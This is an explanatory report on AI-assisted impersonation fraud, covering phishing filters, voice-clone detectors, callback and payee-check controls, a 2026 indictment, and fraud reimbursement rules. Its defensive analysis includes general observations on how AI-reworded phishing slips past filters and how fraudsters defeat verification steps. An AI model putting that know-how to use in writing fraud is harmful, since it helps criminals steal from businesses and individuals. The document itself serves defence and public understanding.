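Copying a voice is also cheap. Barrington and colleagues note that the man who imitated President Biden's voice for calls to voters in January 2024 was paid $150 and used a service that cost as little as $5 a month. A criminal still needs a recording of the managing director, but a conference talk or a voicemail greeting might be enough.

### From clicks to stolen money

These experiments measured either the steps in a fraud before the victim loses money or people's opinions about the fraud. None measured money lost, because researchers can't ethically steal from people.

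| Study | Participants | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* | University staff reading their own email | Clicks |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 people who received phishing emails | Clicks |
| Francia and colleagues | Workers rating emails about their own jobs | Convincingness and stated intentions |
| Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues | People rating emails meant for somebody else | Suspicion |
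| Gressel and colleagues | Volunteers chatting for a week | Trust and installing a harmless app |
| Barrington and colleagues, Lavan and colleagues, *VIPBench* | Listeners comparing or classifying voices | Judgments about who or what was speaking |

A person who clicks on a link usually has to enter a password or agree to a payment before they lose money, and the criminal then has to move the money before a bank stops it. Tailoring could help at some of these steps but not others, so an increase in clicks doesn't imply an equal increase in losses.

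The click data can still show which costs are likely to matter. At 29 cents per click, a criminal would spend $290 on emails for each theft if only one click in a thousand led to one. That is a small expense for someone who expects to steal several thousand dollars. But a criminal who succeeds a thousand times needs accounts to receive a thousand payments, and if each money mule lasts for one or two transfers, that means recruiting at least 500 mules.

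This may be one reason reported losses from business email compromise barely rose between 2023 and 2025. If criminals were already short of accounts to receive stolen money, cheaper emails would have let them approach more clerks but not collect from many more firms.

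## Filters that must judge a single email or call

If AI lets criminals approach more clerks, stopping them will depend more on software that examines each message before the clerk sees it. Such a filter can work without anyone seeing or reporting the message. But the cheapest and oldest filters rely on criminals sending the same message many times.

### What bulk filters look for

An email provider handles mail for many people, so it can see when many of them receive the same message, which no single recipient can. Its filter gives each message a fingerprint, like the codes platforms use to match images, and counts how often that fingerprint appears. It also checks for senders who suddenly send a lot of mail and compares links with lists of known bad sites. After a few early complaints about the fake toll notice, the provider can send the remaining copies to the spam folder.

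Cidon, Gavish and colleagues (2019), in *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise*, explain why email filters fail against business email compromise (BEC). Filters look for signs of malice, such as an infected attachment or a link to a disreputable site, and signs of volume, such as the same text going to hundreds of people. BEC emails usually have neither. In a sample of 3,000, about 60 percent contained no link. In about 12 percent, the criminal first asked only whether the target was free for something urgent, and usually brought up a wire transfer after getting a reply.

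Rewording also changes the fingerprint, and *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) points out that a language model can reword one pretext endlessly.

Providers can also check where an email came from. Three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, help them reject mail that falsely claims to come from a particular domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. They stop a thief from forging a supplier's exact address if the supplier and the clerk's provider have both set them up properly. But the thief can still register a similar domain and send properly authenticated mail from it. Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025) found in *PiMRef* that only 10 percent of the phishing emails in one public collection had a forged sender address.

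### Comparing an email with a relationship

A filter can instead compare an email with the supposed sender's past dealings with the recipient. For example, it can check whether the managing director has written to this clerk before, whether those emails came from the same address, and whether the director normally asks for payments by email. A thief can't easily fake years of earlier correspondence, even if writing a new message takes only seconds.

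Honest people often send email that looks unfamiliar. In *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (2017), Ho, Sharma and colleagues studied almost four years of email at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US research center. Flagging mail from names that had never written before and never became regular correspondents would have produced more than 1.1 million alerts. Flagging familiar names that used a new address would have produced about 1.3 million. Such mail has ordinary explanations, since people write from personal accounts, share names with strangers and send conference invitations. The laboratory knew of fewer than ten spear-phishing attacks in the same period.

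### Why an accurate filter can bury its users in false alarms

A filter's precision, the share of its alarms that are real frauds, depends on three numbers. Let b be the base rate, or the share of all emails that are fraudulent. Let s be the sensitivity, or the share of frauds that the filter flags, and f the false-positive rate, or the share of harmless emails that it flags by mistake. Out of N emails, the filter correctly flags N × b × s and wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × f. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms cancels N:

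**Precision = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)**

Suppose a company's 10,000 employees each receive 100 emails a day, and one of those million emails is fraudulent. The table shows the results for a filter that catches 90 percent of frauds.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.0009% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 8% |
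| 0.0001% | 1 | 47% |

The filter in the third row classifies 99.9 percent of emails correctly, but checking a day's alarms at one minute each would take almost 17 hours, and on most days only one alarm would be a fraud. Lowering the false-positive rate would help much more than catching every fraud instead of 90 percent, which would raise precision only from 0.09 to 0.1 percent.

Accuracy is a particularly misleading measure here, because a filter that let everything through would be 99.9999 percent accurate and catch nothing. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models detected phishing with over 90 percent accuracy, which may be a good result on a test collection with plenty of phishing in it. But if the models misclassified 10 percent of harmless mail, they would be in the first row of the table.

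### A fixed number of alerts: the 2017 design

Ho and colleagues built a detector for emails that led employees to a fake login page. The laboratory's security team said it could easily handle ten alerts a day, so the researchers designed the detector to pick out roughly the ten most suspicious events each day. It examined an email only after somebody had clicked a link in it.

For each click, the detector calculates four numbers. Two describe the linked site: how often employees had visited it before, and how long before the email arrived an employee first visited it. The other two describe the sender and depend on the kind of impersonation. If a thief might be using a colleague's name with an outside address, the detector counts the days on which that name and address had appeared together. It also measures how regularly the name sends mail, because a thief gains most by using a familiar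 name. If a thief might have taken over a colleague's account, the detector measures how often that colleague had previously logged in from the sender's city, and how often other employees had.

The detector then compares each click with other recent clicks. A click scores one point for each other click if it is at least as suspicious on every measure. This invented example uses only two of the four measures.

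| Clicked email | Earlier visits to the linked site | Days this name and address appeared together | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Managing director" at a new address, linking to an unknown site | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Regular newsletter, linking to an unknown site | 0 | 200 | 1 |
| Real director at a new personal address, linking to a newspaper | 50,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Colleague, linking to the newspaper | 50,000 | 200 | 0 |

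The newsletter and the director's personal email don't score highly because each is odd in only one way, while the fake is odd in both. To work in real time, the detector raises an alert when a new click is at least as suspicious as one of the top-ranked clicks of the past month.

The laboratory's records covered 372.5 million emails. The detector caught 17 of the 19 spear-phishing campaigns identified in them, including two successful ones that the security team hadn't known about, with a false-positive rate of about 0.004 percent. Three standard methods for finding unusual events, given the same features and the same limit of ten alerts a day, each caught three or four. The best of them would have needed 91 alerts a day to catch 17.

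Even so, only about one alert in 500 was for a real attack. Analysts could tolerate this because they could dismiss most alerts in two seconds by reading the subject, sender and link, and could get through a month's worth in under 15 minutes. Low precision therefore matters less when alerts are few and quick to check.

Some of the 19 campaigns came from the laboratory's incident records and the rest from alerts raised by earlier versions of the same detector. The count leaves out any attack that both sources missed, so the true detection rate may be lower than 17 out of 19. The detector also depends on the recipient clicking something, so it can't catch a plain request for a clerk to pay an invoice.

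### Headers first, then words: the 2019 design

Cidon and colleagues built BEC-Guard, a detector for those plain requests. Most of the team worked at Barracuda Networks, an email security company that sells the detector. BEC-Guard looks for outsiders who pose as a company's employees, and it works in four steps.

1. The company gives BEC-Guard access to up to a year of old email. The software learns which addresses each employee uses, including personal ones.
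2. When a new email arrives, a first classifier ignores the message and looks at details such as the sender's name and address. Does the name belong to an employee who doesn't normally use that address? Would a reply go somewhere else? Is the name so common that this could be another person?
3. If the email looks like impersonation, a second set of classifiers examines the text and any links. The text classifier gives more weight to words that are frequent in the email but rare in others, and compares the result with past attacks. The link classifier is suspicious of little-known and newly registered sites.
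4. If either of these also finds the email suspicious, the software moves it to a quarantine folder, usually before the employee sees it.

The researchers trained the system's classifiers on half of a sample of 200 million emails, in which they had identified 4,221 attacks, and tested them on the other half.

| | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 100% | 1 in 6,300 | 11.7% |
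| Both stages | 96.9% | 1 in 5.3 million | 98.2% |

The second stage misses about 3 percent of the attacks and removes nearly all the false alarms. It can treat an urgent request or an obscure link as suspicious because it receives only emails that already look like impersonation, among which fraud is much more common. In the formula, the first stage raises b for the second. At the invented company with one fraud in a million emails, the same error rates would still give a high precision, about 84 percent.

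The 96.9 percent is less certain than it looks. Because the sample was so large, the researchers found attacks by first searching for emails that used an employee's name with an unfamiliar address, which is also what the detector looks for. Customers' complaints give some idea of what this search left out. In five organizations that had reported missed attacks, the detector had caught 60 in a month and missed five. Of those five, one had a sender name something like "Accountant", two impersonated people outside the company, and two were wrongly cleared by the text classifier. In the main test, the classifier also missed a request for gift cards, because no earlier attack had asked for them.

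BEC-Guard would have a good chance of stopping an email sent to the clerk from an outside address in the managing director's name. As published, it wouldn't cover an email sent in the supplier's name. The company said it used additional detectors for some of the gaps.

### How filters cope with AI-written text

Both designs predate ChatGPT, but the parts that check senders and logins should work equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Filters that rely on wording are more vulnerable, because typos and grammatical errors used to help them catch malicious email. Attackers have mostly used AI to remove those errors rather than to change their strategies, according to Columbia Engineering's report on a study of real malicious email.

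In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested ten phishing detectors, including the widely used spam filters SpamAssassin and Rspamd. Nine did worse on AI-written text than on human-written text. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the detector that did best on human-written phishing fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on AI-written text. It caught 7.4 percent of the phishing emails written by one DeepSeek model, while another detector caught 87.8 percent of the same emails.

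The human and AI texts came from different collections, so AI may not account for all of the drop. A more controlled comparison used 1,600 phishing messages, each rewritten by three methods, and the method significantly affected which messages the detectors caught. With the freest rewriting, the messages that got through were less likely to contain obvious urgency or requests to log in. So an AI can get a message past some filters by making the same request in milder language.

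Some detectors remain accurate when emails are altered or written by AI. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports 94 percent accuracy for a detector that first corrects deliberate misspellings. It also reports good resistance to phishing written by ChatGPT and Llama. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, had an AI rewrite 3,300 emails six ways each and asked two large language models to sort the results. Rewriting made Qwen-2.5-72B less accurate, but Gemini-3.1-Pro did slightly better on the rewritten emails than on the originals.

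Gemini mistook 33 phishing emails for valid ones and flagged 398 valid emails as phishing. When it was also given the sender, links and attachment names, those numbers fell to 13 and 215. This supports the idea that who sent a message is more informative than its wording, but the test probably exaggerates the benefit. Many of the senders and links were made up by software, which had to use deceptive domains for phishing emails but could use real ones for valid emails.

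Gemini wrongly flagged 215 valid emails. The whole collection, including emails that weren't valid, contained 23,100, so Gemini's error rate on valid emails was at least 0.9 percent. Even that rate would be far too high for ordinary inboxes, because it would produce more than 9,000 false alarms per million harmless emails.

Liu and colleagues' detector, PiMRef, checks the sender's domain, which rewording an email can't change. It works out who the email claims to be from and looks up the domains that person or organization really uses. If the sender's domain isn't one of them and the email asks the reader to do something, PiMRef raises an alarm. Unlike BEC-Guard, it doesn't need an earlier relationship, so it can check a first email from a bank or a conference. It caught 86.4 percent of 14,672 AI-written spear-phishing emails.

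PiMRef's false-positive rate was 0.81 percent. In a separate test on 12,289 real emails, about 90 percent of its alarms were correct, but those emails came partly from spam feeds and honeypots (addresses set up to attract attackers). At the company with one fraud in a million emails, a false-positive rate of 0.81 percent would mean about 8,100 false alarms a day. PiMRef could be useful as one stage in a larger system, or as a warning label that takes a second to read, but it couldn't quarantine mail by itself.

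### When the account is real

All these methods work by detecting a mismatch between the claimed sender and the real one. There is no mismatch if a thief has taken over the supplier's mailbox.

| How the thief sends the invoice | Sender authentication | History of the name and address | What could still expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forges the supplier's exact address | Fails, if both sides have set it up | Normal | The failed check |
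| Registers a similar domain | Passes | Familiar name, new address | The new address |
| Takes over the supplier's mailbox | Passes | Normal | An unusual login, or the new bank account |

*Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organizations to study phishing from hijacked accounts. The team's detector caught 87.3 percent of the known incidents in its test data. Its false-positive rate was below four in a million, but only 23.3 percent of its alarms were correct because such attacks are rare.

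The detector relied mostly on the obscurity of the linked site and the number of recipients. In the data used to design it, 95 percent of the hijacked accounts had sent phishing emails to at least 25 people. So this defense also needs a message to reach a group, though a small one. A thief who uses a supplier's mailbox to send one customer an invoice without a link gives the detector neither signal. The researchers couldn't tell how common such attacks are, because they counted only incidents that someone reported or their own methods found.

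Other researchers had tried to recognize a hijacked account by modeling how and when each employee normally writes. According to the 2019 lateral phishing study, one such system had a false-positive rate of 1 to 10 percent, which would mean at least 10,000 false alarms per million emails. It would presumably do worse now that a language model can imitate the supplier's style.

The best remaining evidence is usually outside the email. The supplier's email provider may notice a login from an unfamiliar city, or a new mailbox rule that deletes outgoing messages to hide them from the owner. The clerk's company can't see either of these. It can notice that the invoice gives a different bank account from the last one, but suppliers sometimes change banks. The clerk can't tell from the email whether this one has, and can't rely on a reply either. In one case in the lateral phishing study, the attacker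 answered recipients who wrote back to ask whether the email was genuine.

### What caller ID can prove

A phone company has even less information than an email provider. Before the clerk answers, the company knows little more than the calling number and the route the call took.

Callers can forge the number that appears on the screen. To make this harder, phone companies in the United States and Canada use a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company where the call starts attaches a digital signature, and the company that delivers it checks the signature. There are three levels:

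- **Full attestation:** the company knows the customer and confirms that the customer may use the number.
- **Partial attestation:** it knows the customer but can't confirm the right to the number.
- **Gateway attestation:** it knows only where the call entered its network, as with many calls from abroad.

Even full attestation shows only that the caller is allowed to use the number. It doesn't identify the person speaking or show that they are honest. A criminal who rents a number can get full attestation for it, much as one who registers a domain can pass the email checks.

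Caller ID authentication is more useful if the thief forges the managing director's own number, because the call should then lack full attestation. But legitimate calls can lack it too, because some older phone equipment can't carry the signature. A company that blocked every call without full attestation would block many real customers.

### Phones that listen for scams

Software that analyzes the conversation has much more evidence for judging a call. Google introduced such a feature, Scam Detection, on its Pixel phones in 2024. An AI model on the phone checks the call for patterns common in fraud, such as a supposed bank employee urging the listener to move money quickly. If it finds one, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and shows a warning while the victim can still hang up.

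Google made several choices to protect privacy. The feature is off until the owner turns it on. The phone processes the audio itself and doesn't keep it or send it to Google. The phone also beeps so that the other person knows the feature is running. The feature doesn't run during calls with people in the owner's contacts.

Leaving out contacts probably reduces false alarms as well. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of scam calls and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. If one call in 1,000 is a scam, only about 8 percent of its warnings will be correct. If it checks only calls from unknown numbers, and one in 20 of those is a scam, about 83 percent of its warnings will be correct. Excluding contacts raises the proportion of scams among the calls checked, much as the first stage of BEC-Guard does for emails. But if the thief forges the managing director's number and the clerk has it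 saved, the phone may treat the call as coming from a contact and skip the screening.

Some honest calls will also sound like fraud. A bank's real fraud department may ring unexpectedly, ask the customer to confirm their identity and say the matter is urgent. A real managing director may need an invoice paid by five o'clock.

Processing calls on the phone keeps them away from the company, but software still monitors two people, and only one of them chose to turn it on. A service that sent calls to a company's servers could use larger models and compare calls with each other, which might reveal a script used on hundreds of victims. It would also store private conversations, or at least be able to. Email filters reduce privacy too. Barracuda trained BEC-Guard on 2.5 billion emails from 1,500 customers, with their permission. The 2017 detector at Lawrence Berkeley used no email text, and the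 names and addresses it used were scrambled. Email filters can get a good deal of information from who writes to whom, but call filters have to process the conversation to get more than the phone number.

### Software that detects cloned voices

People are poor at telling cloned voices from real ones, so a phone might run software that checks calls for traces of artificial speech. The software can do this without understanding the conversation, but it works only if those traces remain after the phone network compresses the speech and, on traditional lines, removes most sound above about 4,000 hertz.

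The public test ASVspoof 2021 addresses this problem. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) describes its 181,566 recordings, which include speech from 13 systems absent from the detectors' training data. The organizers sent the recordings through seven kinds of channel, including traditional phone lines. Detectors train only on clean audio, so the test resembles a call in which a criminal uses a new voice generator over an ordinary phone.

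Compression causes detectors to make errors, and the type of error depends on the compression method. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found that detectors made more mistakes as the amount of data per second fell. With two of the compression methods they tried, the detectors mostly mistook real voices for fakes, while with a third they more often accepted fakes as real. These were new AI-based methods rather than the ones phone companies normally use, so the exact pattern may not hold for an ordinary call. But the results mean that a single error rate can't describe how well a detector works on every phone line.

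The base rate of fakes is a bigger difficulty. About 90 percent of the ASVspoof recordings are fake. On that collection, a detector that caught 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the real voices would be correct in more than 99 percent of its alarms. If one phone call in 10,000 used a cloned voice, only about one in 500 of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

A company could improve those odds by running the detector only on calls that ask for a payment, just as BEC-Guard examines an email's text only if the email already looks like impersonation. An alarm would still show only that the voice was artificial, which isn't proof of fraud. Some people who have lost their voices speak through a clone of their own, and businesses use synthetic voices for routine calls. The detector would also miss a skilled human impressionist.

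## How an impersonation fraud moves money and which checks can stop it

After a thief fools a firm's clerk on the phone, the clerk still has to order a payment, the firm's bank has to send it, another bank has to accept it, and the thief has to move the money out of the banks' reach. At each of these steps, somebody could stop the fraud without working out whether the voice was real.

### The $129 million indictment

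On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. It accuses the three men of taking part in a scheme that used AI to impersonate chief executives and lawyers and took about $129 million from companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), police arrested them in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and US extradition requests are pending. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Prosecutors have not proved these allegations in court, and the men are presumed innocent.

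The group targeted thousands of companies, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) dates the scheme from July 2024 to February 2026 and lists six victims' losses, from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. These losses average $5.3 million, about 43 times the average loss in the FBI's 2025 complaints about business email compromise.

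Those six losses add up to only $31.9 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about 24 companies paid in all. Even if 100 companies paid smaller amounts, they would be no more than 5 percent of 2,000 targets. So most of the companies ignored or detected the approach, but the group could still make a lot of money from the few that paid.

The case also suggests that the FBI's count of AI-related fraud misses a lot of money. Spread evenly over 20 months, $129 million comes to about $77 million a year, so one group may have taken more through AI impersonation in 2025 than the $30 million the FBI tagged as AI-related across all BEC complaints that year. The comparison is rough because some victims were outside the United States, others may never have complained to the FBI, and the losses may not have been spread evenly.

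### The alleged sequence

*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes an attempted fraud against a New York investment firm in October 2024. An employee received a message from someone posing as the chief executive about a deal that required a nondisclosure agreement. The message directed the employee to a second impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a prominent firm. The employee authorized a $2.85 million transfer, but the investment firm's operations department stopped it.

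The table sets out the sequence that prosecutors describe, with checks that could interrupt it.

| What the group allegedly did | A check that could stop it | What can defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote to an employee as the CEO, sometimes through an electronic signature service such as DocuSign | Calling the CEO on a number from the company directory | The "CEO" calls first, so the employee sees no need to |
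| Asked for secrecy, in at least one case with a nondisclosure agreement | A company rule that no deal is secret from the people who approve payments | Real executives who make exceptions |
| Called in the CEO's voice, sometimes with video | Asking something only the real CEO would know | An employee who hardly knows the CEO |
| Sent the employee to a fake lawyer | Calling the law firm on a number the employee looked up | The employee uses the number in the message |
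| Had the employee wire the money | Approval by a second person, a check of the payee's name, or a delay | A trusting approver, an account with a plausible name, or a fraud that outlasts the delay |
| Converted the money to cryptocurrency | Reporting the fraud in time for a bank to freeze the money | Nobody notices soon enough |

### Calling back

Out-of-band verification means confirming a request through a separate channel that the requester did not supply. The clerk hangs up, finds the managing director's number in the company directory and calls to ask about the payment. If a supplier seems to have changed banks, the clerk calls the number on an old contract, not the one on the new invoice. This works however good the cloned voice was, because the thief usually can't control who answers.

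A thief can occasionally take over the number itself through a SIM swap, by getting a phone company to move it to a different phone. The thief would have to do this before the clerk called, and reported SIM swaps are fairly rare. The FBI received 971 complaints about them in 2025, compared with 24,768 about BEC. A more common problem is probably that the clerk doesn't call at all, either because the request seems genuine or because questioning the boss is awkward.

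For that reason, the rule should apply to every new or changed bank account, even when the clerk isn't suspicious. Suppose a firm pays 200 such accounts a year and each call takes ten minutes. At $40 an hour, the calls would cost about $1,330 a year. Preventing one loss of $123,000, the FBI's average for BEC, would cover more than 90 years of calls.

A callback rule avoids the many false alarms that an email filter raises when fraud is rare, because an honest supplier only has to answer the phone. If the firm requires the call every time, a clerk can also call the director back without implying distrust.

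### Why the scheme needed a lawyer

An employee who doubts a strange request may want someone else to confirm it. The fake lawyer seemed independent, but the fake chief executive had made the introduction.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let a be the chance that a fraudulent request gets past the employee's own judgment, and b the chance that a second person then confirms it. The chance that the fraud survives both is:

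**Chance of success = a × b**

Suppose a is 50 percent. If the employee looks up the law firm and calls its switchboard, a real lawyer will almost never confirm a deal that doesn't exist. If b is 1 percent, the fraud succeeds 0.5 percent of the time. If the employee instead calls the number in the message, the impostor will always confirm the deal, so b is 100 percent and the fraud still succeeds half the time, even though the employee feels safer for having checked.

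A lawyer can also ask for secrecy convincingly, since lawyers work on confidential deals. According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), Soall mainly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". The script included language meant to convince employees not to discuss the calls with colleagues, who might have objected.

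Prosecutors say the group used AI to imitate lawyers as well as executives, but imitating the lawyers may have required little AI. An employee who had never spoken to a particular lawyer couldn't have recognized the real voice, so a confident person with a script might have done just as well.

### The Arup video call and the Ferrari question

In early 2024, criminals defrauded Arup, a British engineering company, by impersonating several of its staff at once. An employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, and suspected phishing. The employee became less suspicious after joining a video call with what looked like the financial officer and several colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake. The employee sent about HK$200 million ($25 million) to five bank accounts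 in 15 transfers, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

Several familiar faces are normally good evidence that a video call is genuine, because it would be hard to recruit that many colleagues into a fraud. At Arup they were no better evidence than one face, because the same criminals had produced them all. Police believed the criminals had prepared the video in advance from public footage. If so, an unexpected question might have exposed the fraud.

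In July 2024, an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received a call from someone doing a good imitation of the southern Italian accent of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The call followed WhatsApp messages, supposedly from Vigna, about a confidential acquisition. The executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up, Bloomberg reported that month.

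That question worked because the answer was recent and private. But a criminal who had been reading Vigna's email might have known it, and many employees have never discussed books with their chief executive. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, reports that the group in the New York case contacted lower-level employees, who would be less likely to have such a question ready. They could still have called back on a known number. A company could also agree on a code word in advance, as long as nobody put it in an email a thief might read.

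### Second approvals, payee names and delays

At the New York investment firm, the impostors had already deceived the employee when the operations department intervened. Requiring approval from someone who hasn't spoken to the impostors makes the fraud harder, because they have to deceive that person too. But the approver has to check the request independently. If the approver signs because the clerk says the director has already confirmed the payment, the impostors have had to deceive only the clerk.

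Payee-name matching compares the name that the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. Most British banks do this under Confirmation of Payee, and since October 2025 banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check on euro transfers. The check can catch a thief who gives a supplier's name with someone else's account number. In the United States, a bank that receives a wire can generally rely on the account number alone unless it knows that the name doesn't match.

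Name matching is less useful when the criminal chooses the account name as well as the account number. A fake lawyer can say that the money must go to a holding company created for the deal, and if the criminals have opened an account in that company's name, the names will match. A check that works within one country also may not be available for a payment to another. *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* (Li, 2026) reports that the receiving accounts in the New York scheme were in at least nine countries, from Portugal to Singapore.

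Delaying the first payment to a new account gives people time to discover a fraud. At Arup, the 15 transfers went to five accounts, so at most five of them were first payments. If the bank had held only those, it might have stopped less than half the money. A better rule would treat an account as new until somebody had confirmed it by phone or a set number of days had passed.

Criminals can try to outlast a delay by keeping the employee convinced, and the secrecy they ask for makes this easier. A day's delay does little good if the employee talks only to the criminals. A delay is more useful combined with a callback, because the employee can make the call while the bank still has the money.

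### The account that receives the money

The receiving bank can look for fraud without reading the message or hearing the call. Suppose a company opened an account last month, received almost nothing, and then received $5 million and tried to send it to a cryptocurrency exchange within the hour. That pattern is suspicious whether the victim received a crude email or a perfect imitation of the managing director. The bank can notice it even if the criminal has only one victim.

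Honest customers sometimes move money in similar ways. A new company may receive its first investment, or a law firm may forward the payment for a building. A bank that froze every large payment into a new account would stop many legitimate deals. But it can ask the account holder for a contract or an invoice, and it can ask the sending bank to contact its customer.

Reporting an account can also protect other victims if the fraudsters reuse it, but reuse varies. The Arup employee sent an average of three transfers to each account, but because they all came from one victim, they don't show that the accounts were reused against others. A money mule may last for only one or two transfers, in which case reporting the account will protect few later victims, though it may help investigators find whoever recruited the mule.

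Different groups of criminals may also use the same launderer. According to Edelson, the indictment alleges that Hazan boasted of laundering more than $400 million in the previous three years. That is more than three times what the impersonation scheme allegedly took. A boast is weak evidence, but if the figure is roughly right, most of the money came from elsewhere. Tracing one launderer's accounts could then expose frauds that share no wording, voice or victim.

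### Getting money back

When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer quickly, the FBI can try to have the money frozen before the criminal moves it on. The bureau's Recovery Asset Team handled 3,900 such incidents in 2025, involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and froze $679 million, or 58 percent, according to Security Point Break (2026). In one case, the team froze $1.3 million after a business email compromise fraud on a property purchase (Adams and Reese, *FBI releases 2025 internet crime report*).

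Other victims shouldn't expect to recover 58 percent of their money. The team's cases averaged about $300,000, and the team presumably could act only when some of the money might still be recoverable. Even if all 3,900 incidents had been BEC, they would have equaled less than a sixth of that year's BEC complaints. The results do show that money can sometimes be recovered after a transfer is complete, so the clerk's firm should call its bank as soon as it suspects a fraud.

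Criminals try to shorten the time available to recover the money by converting it. In the New York case, the group allegedly turned the wired money into cryptocurrency to hide its source, then divided the proceeds. A bank can't reverse a cryptocurrency payment as it might a bank transfer. Some exchanges and issuers can freeze funds, but investigators have to trace the money to them first.

### Warning people who are still paying

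Investigators have more time to intervene in investment fraud because victims often pay repeatedly over weeks or months. In January 2024 the FBI launched Operation Level Up to find and contact victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, often before they realize anything is wrong.

Cryptocurrency makes recovery harder, but it can also help investigators find victims. Most payments appear on a public ledger, so an investigator who knows one address that a criminal uses can see other payments into it. The ledger doesn't give the payers' names, but an exchange that sold them the cryptocurrency may have them. In a related San Diego investigation, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026), agents identified victims through complaints to the FBI, then interviewed them and analyzed financial and cryptocurrency records.

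The table shows Operation Level Up's running totals. The first row comes from Nextgov's *FBI notified over 4,300 victims of 'pig butchering' crypto scams* (2025), the second from Orrick (2025) and the third from the IRS.

| Date | Victims notified | Share who didn't know | Estimated savings | Savings per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | More than 4,300 | About 76% | More than $285 million | About $66,000 |
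| June 30, 2025 | 6,475 | 77% | Nearly $401 million | About $62,000 |
| April 2026 | Almost 9,000 | Not given | $562 million | About $62,000 |

If the share stayed close to the FBI's 78 percent for 2025, about 7,000 of the 9,000 learned of the fraud from an agent.

The savings are harder to verify because nobody can observe how much more these people would have lost. Some might have run out of money or become suspicious the next day, while others might have borrowed against their homes. The operation is also small compared with the fraud. Its estimated savings grew by about $277 million in the 14 months to April 2026, or about $240 million a year. Reported losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud were $7.2 billion in 2025, about 30 times that annual figure.

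An agent who makes one of these calls has to persuade a stranger that a trusted friend or adviser is a criminal. The victim has good reason to doubt the agent, since criminals impersonate the FBI too. *Fake FBI social media scams are on the rise* (Hale, 2026) reports warnings that such scams are defrauding people who have already been victims.

An official quoted in TribLive's *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes* said that agents give the people they call a way to verify them. That method is safe only if it leads to a contact the victim can find independently, because a fake agent could also offer a number to call, just as the fake chief executive offered a lawyer. The victim should end the call, look up the nearest FBI office and ask for the agent by name.

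### Who should bear the loss

Banks have more reason to look for fraud if they have to pay for it. Since October 7, 2024, the UK has required banks and other payment companies to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer to a criminal, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving companies split the cost equally, which gives the receiving bank a direct reason to investigate suspicious accounts.

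In the first three months of the new rules, victims got back 86 percent of the money lost in the cases covered, according to the UK's Payment Systems Regulator. Under the mostly voluntary arrangements of 2023, victims of this kind of fraud got back 67 percent. The two figures don't cover exactly the same cases, so the difference isn't a precise measure of the new rules' effect.

Critics argued that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. To limit this, the rules let companies deduct up to £100 from a claim and refuse customers who were grossly negligent, although neither exception applies to customers whose vulnerability contributed to the loss. A person who believes the managing director is on the phone also isn't weighing up the chance of a refund. The objection is stronger for dubious investments, where a customer might suspect a fraud but take the risk anyway.

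So far, case numbers don't suggest that customers have become much more careless. UK Finance, the banking trade association, counted about 186,000 cases in 2024, 20 percent fewer than in 2023. In the first half of 2025, the first full half-year under the new rules, cases fell by 8 percent from a year earlier, but losses rose by 12 percent. This is only moderate evidence against the objection, because banks may have blocked enough fraud to hide a change in customers' behavior.

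A stronger objection is that the rules will slow down honest payments. Since late October 2024, UK banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days. The country's main instant payment system handles about five billion payments a year, so 186,000 fraud cases amount to roughly one for every 27,000 payments. If banks wrongly held just 0.1 percent of honest payments, they would delay about five million a year. Someone could lose a flat because a false alarm held up their deposit. Banks can reduce this harm by concentrating on large first payments to new accounts, but they can't eliminate it.

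Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 16, 2024, makes compensation depend on whether banks and phone companies met their duties. Banks must, for example, send alerts about outgoing payments and impose a 12-hour wait on risky transactions after someone sets up a new digital security token. Phone companies must filter text messages for scams. If the bank fails in its duties, it pays for the loss. If only the phone company fails, it pays. If neither fails, the customer bears the loss.

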